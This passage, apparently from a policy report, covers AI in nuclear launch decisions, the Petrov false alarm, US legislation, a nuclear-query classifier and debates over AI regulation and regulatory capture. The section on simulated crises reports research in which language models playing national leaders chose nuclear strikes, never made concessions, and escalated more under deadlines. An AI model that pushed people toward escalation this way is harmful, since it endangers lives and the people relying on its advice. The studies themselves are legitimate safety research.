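3. If they think it may be, senior commanders brief the president and describe the prepared options for retaliation.
4. The president, who alone can order a launch, chooses an option and confirms their identity with a code.
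5. Military staff send the order to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

This leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide. The president doesn't have to decide that fast, since submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later. But an attack might destroy the land-based missiles in their silos, which creates pressure to launch them based on a warning.

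Militaries could use AI at any of these steps. Software could distinguish rocket flames from other bright objects, estimate the likelihood of an attack from all the sensor reports, or recommend a response and predict the enemy's reply. At the extreme, it could send the launch order itself. Even a program that only filters satellite images can affect the launch decision, because everyone later in the chain depends on its results.

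US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants to use AI in the steps before a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI could help people handle large amounts of data and decide faster, but that a person must always make the decision. In public, he described AI's purposes more than particular systems, so outsiders can't tell how much AI already contributes to judging a warning.

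Some specialists want more automation. In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons leave presidents too little time to respond, and proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided beforehand. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, although a few officers apparently remained involved. Leaders who are sure their country will retaliate have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But if an automatic system mistook something else for an attack, it could start a war without anyone deciding to.

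### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for his country's new early-warning satellites. The computers signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were unusually tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

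Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war can't be verified, because he had no power to launch missiles and his superiors might also have recognised the mistake. American computers had produced false warnings too, in 1979 because of a training program and in 1980 because of a faulty chip.

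Bayes' rule shows why Petrov was right to want confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one night in 10,000. The satellites detect it 99% of the time, but they raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real. That chance rises to about 99% if equally reliable radar also detects an attack, and falls to about 0.1% if it doesn't.

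Confirmation is worth that much only if the satellites and the radar make mistakes for different reasons. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and an officer would mistake them for independent confirmations.

AI might also have helped Petrov. A program trained on years of satellite images could perhaps have recognised sunlit clouds. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulations, and they couldn't be sure how the program would behave in a situation unlike the simulations. An officer who has seen the program give the right answer many times may also stop questioning it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't prevent it.

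### What legislators have done

Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, which would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Republican, sponsored it in the House. ProPublica's record of the Senate bill shows no action after its referral to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, and the bill expired with that Congress. Fox News reported that Markey also proposed the ban as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill.

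In December 2024 Congress passed a weaker provision as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The declaration makes a change of policy more embarrassing, but it does not prohibit any use of AI.

A month earlier, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Peru and jointly affirmed for the first time that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it did not include Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer's recommendation came from a colleague or a program.

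Congress is now considering an outright ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the ban in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10, 2026. Most of the draft's text on AI comes from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The ban will become law only if both chambers pass a final text that includes it. It has better prospects than Markey's bill had, because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year.

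The ban is narrower than the policy it would reinforce. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, quoted by Common Dreams, requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" includes the analysis and advice that come before an order, while the committee's ban covers only the decision itself. The draft also omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Petrov's command centre would have complied with a law against launches by machines, because people already made the decisions there.

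Other parts of the draft address errors earlier in the chain. Military AI and autonomous weapons would need human supervision and a way for people to stop them. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses, and its testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and the draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

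### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave a model control of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could send messages and take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Five models each played 30 games, ten starting from a calm world, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

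GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The explanation GPT-4-Base generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues called their experiment a proof of concept. The large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that safety training made a difference. This is only partly reassuring, because users can undo that training, most easily in open-weight models.

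Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a more detailed game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one.

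Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two. The table shows how often it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, both through simulated accidents) |

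In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. That figure probably overstates how often a model fired a weapon, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above a limited strike. A model that only made the threat would still count as having passed the lower level.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost military forces in nuclear combat, but the scoring had no separate penalty for civilian deaths. The models' instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. A human player trying to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne had no human players for comparison.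 He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

Even so, the scoring doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. They never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

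The most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and never beat another model. When the scenario set a time limit, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it the safest of the three models. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't completely separate their effects.

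Nobody can turn these percentages into a probability of war, because there were only 21 games, the models were playing characters, and no government has connected them to its missiles. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes, but he expects armed forces to use them for choosing targets, judging the risk of escalation and communicating in a crisis.

His results therefore matter most for the stage when advisers brief a leader. A president who consulted a model with ten minutes left would be giving it a deadline, and GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. The games can't show what the model would advise in a real crisis, but they give armed forces a good reason to test any AI adviser under time pressure before relying on it.

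### Why advice alone doesn't make a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a design and fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enriching it that far takes an industrial plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. These plants are expensive and hard to hide, and governments use export controls and international inspections to prevent their misuse.

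The budget of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that producing the uranium and plutonium was harder than designing the bombs. More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the material was produced, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. In less than three years, they produced a design that experts judged credible. A chatbot might help people without doctorates produce such a design, but they would still need uranium to build the bomb.

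Suppose a group has a one-in-1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is one in 5,000. If AI raised the chance of building the weapon to 60%, the overall chance would triple to three in 5,000. But even perfect advice on the design could not raise the overall chance above one in 1,000.

Biological weapons have no obstacle quite like this. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, the equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory, and a contagious microbe multiplies by itself. Knowledge and practical skill therefore make up more of the difficulty, so good advice can remove more of it.

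AI advice could help a state more than it helps a terrorist group, because a state can pay for enrichment plants and hire engineers to run them. But a state can also employ its own specialists and run open-weight models, so an American chatbot's refusals would probably slow it only a little. Someone could also build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It needs no fissile material, but it would kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion.

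### A filter for nuclear questions

AI companies struggle to test what their models know about nuclear weapons because much of the information is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's warheads. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), government experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude in a top-secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

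On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its task as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To protect users' privacy, they tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*.

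Anthropic reports that in that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed made up 3.8% of the total. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

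Nearly all real users' questions about nuclear subjects are innocent, which creates the same difficulty Petrov faced. If 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 100 innocent conversations along with nine or ten harmful ones. People or other software would then have to check the results.

Something like this happened when Anthropic began using the classifier on some of Claude's conversations. It flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East, and Anthropic recognised the mistake after another program summarised several flagged conversations together. The success Anthropic describes involved its own testers, who asked deliberately suspicious questions without knowing the classifier was running. This success is evidence that the classifier works, but not that would-be bomb-makers are using Claude.

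Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the underlying tests meant much. In October 2025 she told *Wired* that if the NNSA had tested a model with no training on sensitive nuclear material, the results would not show that the agency's questions had been thorough, because the model might not have contained any secrets. She also objected to giving largely unregulated companies access to sensitive nuclear information.

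Her point about the tests is a good one, and outsiders can't answer it while the results remain undisclosed. It applies less to the classifier, which classifies users' requests, because a person who spends weeks asking how to build a bomb is worth noticing even if the model can't help.

In remarks on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf also accuses Anthropic of focusing on future catastrophes and neglecting present harms. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that attention to CBRN weapons has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They suggest that commercial models may need to be kept out of military systems altogether, which goes further than the senators' proposal to ban AI only from the launch decision.

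### Who gains from nuclear warnings

Some nuclear specialists object to the comparison between AI and nuclear war in the 2023 statement on extinction. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called the claim that AI could cause extinction "BS" and the statement "a 'look at me' by software people". She named global warming and nuclear weapons as "real, existing risks". Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies with such grave fears about their technology kept releasing and improving it.

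Rofer has a point, since about 12,000 nuclear warheads already exist. But her objection doesn't justify letting AI influence launch decisions. The more dangerous those warheads are, the more it matters what information the people who control them get from software.

AI companies have little to gain from warnings about AI in nuclear launch decisions, beyond making their products sound powerful. A ban on that use would put none of their competitors out of business, so the charge of regulatory capture hardly applies. The warnings could even cost them sales. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon agreements in July 2025 of the same size as Anthropic's. Public fear of military AI would make such agreements harder to defend.

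A company has more to gain from warnings about bomb-making than from warnings about launch decisions. When Anthropic proposed wider cooperation with the Energy Department, it cited the nuclear classifier as an example of their past work together. It also offered to share the method with other AI companies. The offer is generous if the classifier is valuable, but it could also make such classifiers a standard that developers of open-weight models can't meet.

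If Anthropic hoped the nuclear partnership would win it lasting favour in Washington, it was disappointed within seven months of the classifier's announcement. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that on February 27, 2026 the administration told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over safeguards. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company called a punishment (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

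The legislators and arms-control specialists who warn about launches have interests too. Markey had opposed nuclear weapons for decades, so fear of AI helped a cause he already supported. His 2023 amendments would also have moved money from developing nuclear weapons to vaccine research. Arms-control organisations depend on donors who worry about nuclear war. But these interests have nothing to do with selling AI, and they don't explain why Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the ban.

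Advocates of a ban can still exaggerate. Markey urged Congress to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons "before it's too late", although Pentagon policy already required a person to make the launch decision. A stronger argument for his bill is that a later administration could change that policy without asking Congress.

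## Who would gain and who would pay under the proposed rules

Most of the proposed rules, unlike a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, would cost some company money, so the charge of regulatory capture can be checked against them. If the charge is right, the rules that leading AI companies ask for should either cost smaller competitors proportionally more or keep open-weight models off the market.

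### A duty on DNA sellers

In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and keep records of them. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Dozens of specialists in biology and national security also signed.

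The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the screening bill that Senators Cotton and Klobuchar had already introduced, would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the United States, and for companies that make or resell the machines that produce it. Sellers would have to check orders against an official list of dangerous sequences, verify who their customers are, and share information about suspicious orders to catch anyone who splits an order among several sellers. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and anyone who receives federal money could buy only from sellers that comply.

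Sellers would pay to meet these duties, none of which falls on AI companies. The bill doesn't exempt small sellers, but it offers sellers technical help with doubtful orders and lets them review orders from universities faster.

Several sellers want the law anyway. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and the Office of Sen. Cotton lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which also supports the bill, points out that many leading American biotech firms already meet such standards. A company that already pays for screening benefits when its cheaper competitors have to pay for it too, so if the bill protects anyone from competition, it protects the established DNA sellers. These sellers may also think that everyone should screen.

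AI companies would gain less directly. Another industry would pay to reduce a danger that AI may contribute to, and AI companies could cite the screening to argue against stricter limits on their models. But screening would also make open-weight models less dangerous, which weakens the case for restricting them. A company using warnings about bioweapons to get rid of free competitors would therefore have good reason to oppose this bill.

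The words "artificial intelligence" don't appear in the bill. Its stated reasons are that gene synthesis is becoming more accessible and that people are getting better at designing new sequences, so a legislator could support the bill while believing that chatbots give no uplift.

### The state laws

California's legislature passed a much stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have created a state agency to oversee these models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

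SB 1047 would have suited a leading company that wanted to burden its competitors, especially those with open-weight models, because a developer would have stayed partly responsible for copies that other people had cheaply altered. But OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, even though Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should make such rules. Meta, which gave its models away, also opposed the bill.

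Anthropic first asked legislators to let the state act only after harm had occurred. After the legislators narrowed the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but asked for rules based more firmly on evidence.

The companies' opposition is evidence against the theory that they jointly used fear in 2024 to obtain strict rules. It better supports the other accusation, that some of them liked to discuss catastrophe but resisted laws meant to prevent one.

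SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. A second analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized companies. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which saved the largest companies money.

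Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements. Anthropic's support is consistent with its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would have exempted start-ups and very small companies.

The law imposes the same duties on open-weight and closed developers, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In practice, a revenue threshold favours open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away usually earns less than one that sells access. Meta is an exception, since its revenue comes from advertising.

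New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried publicly that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, and signed it that December. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

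New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its August 2026 sales rate of $65 billion a year. Flat fines like this one hurt smaller companies more, but developers below the threshold are exempt.

Illinois adopted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the kind of provision California had dropped. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three.

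### What the companies want from Congress

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which several of these laws use, would rarely affect a ten-person start-up. As a rough estimate, if a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model at that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million, before salaries and failed attempts. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same threshold would apply to models that cost about $14 million to train.

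Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Four months later, critics attacked the company for asking for too little.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

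Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further limits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

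The draft would also have overridden the three state laws that Anthropic had helped pass and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for what counts as a safe model. Hashim, who wants strict rules, attributes this to the company's experience with an administration that had targeted it. That is plausible, because a company the government has punished would want a judge to review the government's decisions. But the same provisions would protect a company that really had built a dangerous model.

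Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected the proposals it had published in June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also proposed writing the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, which would then override the states' laws. The proposal would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models.

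The largest developers would save the most money if state laws were overridden, because these laws mostly bind them. They would also no longer have to worry that a state might pass something stricter. Still, overriding state laws doesn't fit the usual picture of regulatory capture very well. Only a large company can afford lawyers in fifty states, so one that wanted to burden smaller competitors might prefer fifty sets of rules.

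In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies had asked senators for rules at odds with much of Anthropic's draft. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition called for mandatory audits and for standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and urged Congress to let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter even though its head, Brad Carson, is on good enough terms with Amodei to have commented on a draft of his June essay.

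### The three bills in Congress

Three federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while companies thought it did too much. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to its "aggressive auditing regime". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

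The July version, which Trahan has since revised, shows how a law can vary its costs by size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three groups:

- Everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would publish a report on its abilities and risks, and report serious incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
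- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also pay a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

A company in the middle group that spent $20 million a year on compliance would add at most 6% to what it already spent on AI. The most expensive duty would fall on only a few companies, including those that warn most about catastrophe. However, a laboratory could spend billions on a dangerous model, sell nothing and stay in the lowest group. Any revenue threshold that protects small competitors has this problem, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

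The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for 90 at a time. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Under Anthropic's later draft, the department would instead have to go to court before acting. An order could stop an open-weight developer from releasing a model but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

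Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three proposals, it comes closest to the licensing-office queue that David Sacks predicted. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it might add less delay than it seems to.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. This could be hardest on open-weight developers if the final text held them responsible for copies they don't run. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,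 2026), Jacobs defends the bill by arguing that no industry should police itself. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to begin.

| Measure | Who would pay | Threshold | Positions | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-synthesis bill | Sellers of DNA, RNA and synthesis machines | None | AI executives and several sellers in favour | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers, computing providers, auditors | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million training cost | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Musk in favour; Anthropic mixed | Some responsibility for altered copies |
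| SB 53 | Mainly large developers | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million revenue | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI sought alternatives | Same duties as closed models |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | $500 million revenue | Anthropic critical at first, later in favour | Same duties as closed models |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Computing power | Anthropic in favour | Testing before release |
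| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers, rising with size | Computing power, revenue and spending | Some industry opposition to audits | Orders useful only before release |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Most advanced models | Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers, and taxpayers for evaluators | Frontier models | Two Democrats and a Republican | Government tests, possible liability |

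### Campaign money and lobbying

Opponents of strict rules started with more campaign money than supporters. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

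In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson founded the group with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The group's stated aims included targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. Critics of Anthropic's October draft thought the company was proposing to override state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones.

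These sums show that both sides care about the outcome, but not which side is right about the danger. They do suggest that AI companies aren't united behind the alarm. Brockman helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law on catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that in 2026 he and Altman also published a call for standards to keep people "in control of the future". He could hold both positions if he wants federal standards but dislikes state ones. Irwin expects far more AI money in the 2028 election than in the midterms.

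OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying from a low base. In mandatory reports to Congress, OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic disclosed $280,000 in 2023 and $720,000 in 2024. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, roughly four times as much as the two together, though it also lobbies on privacy, child safety and many other issues.

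These reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. A rise in total spending therefore doesn't show whether the company asked for stricter or weaker rules. A leaked draft like Anthropic's, or a public letter like OpenAI's to Newsom, is much better evidence of what a company wants.

### What legislators stand to gain or lose

Rules on AI are popular, so a politician can gain from proposing them. Hashim and colleagues describe an article in which Representative Nathaniel Moran tells fellow Republicans that to win in 2028 they should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards. Trahan makes a similar argument to Democrats. Wiener and Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, both ran for Congress in 2026 and could campaign on them.

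The timing of the federal bills fits this explanation less well. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline on November 19, just after the midterm elections. Schiff, who isn't up for reelection until 2030, announced his bill on December 3. He could still want publicity, and his office's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called the AI he wants to regulate the "most dangerous".

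In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff notes that many AI companies and their workers are in California. He writes that they have told him about an existential threat for years and that he is glad the biggest companies want regulation. He may be well informed, but he has learned much of what he knows from companies with a stake in the law. Still, his bill would require more of them than Anthropic's draft would.

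Legislators who oppose the industry can become political targets, as Bores did for Leading the Future. Legislators may also own shares in companies their decisions affect, and must disclose trades above $1,000. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Her family's disclosures for that summer show that her husband bought Nvidia shares. The purchases establish a financial interest but not a motive, and she had other possible reasons to oppose the bill, including the many AI workers in her district.

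Because OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet publicly traded, a legislator who wanted to invest in AI would have bought shares in companies such as Nvidia, which sells more chips when developers build faster. Owning such shares gives a legislator a reason to resist a slowdown, so it can't easily explain why a legislator would exaggerate the danger.

### Where the capture charge fits

The gene-synthesis bill supports the charge of self-interested fear-mongering only against DNA sellers. The state AI laws give it little support, because they exempt most small companies from most requirements and put the costs on the largest. A disclosure law could still lead to stricter rules, but Anthropic's draft would have made that harder.

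Requiring approval before release could delay newcomers more than established companies and keep some open-weight models off the market. Amodei's June proposal and the MONITOR Act both carry this risk. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would reduce it but leave some dangerous models untested. Deadlines for the regulator would also help, without leaving those models untested.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, which could help the leading companies even though none of them wrote the bill. Suppose one company's model scores 100 on a capability measure, a competitor's scores 80, and neither may improve by more than 20% a year. After a year they score 120 and 96, and the competitor can never catch up as long as the leader keeps improving by the full 20%. If CAISI instead set a ceiling of 120 for everyone, the competitor could reach it in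 a little over two years by improving 20% a year. Both rules would slow the most capable models, but only the limit on yearly improvement would protect the leader's position.

Anthropic's October draft would also have protected companies by making it hard for the government to use its power to stop a model, whether Anthropic's or a competitor's. Stigler's theory covers this kind of benefit, since an industry can gain from weak rules that replace stricter ones. Sacks's version of the charge, that Anthropic frightens legislators into burdening everyone else, doesn't explain why the company would ask for rules that also protect its competitors.

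## Whether the companies act as if they believe their warnings

An executive gives up very little by issuing a warning, so critics of AI companies look at what those companies do with their own models and money. An act is good evidence of belief if it would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and classifies signals by when the sender makes the sacrifice. A company spends money at the start if it builds a testing laboratory, and keeps spending if it runs filters on every conversation. If it makes a public promise, it loses something only if it breaks its word.

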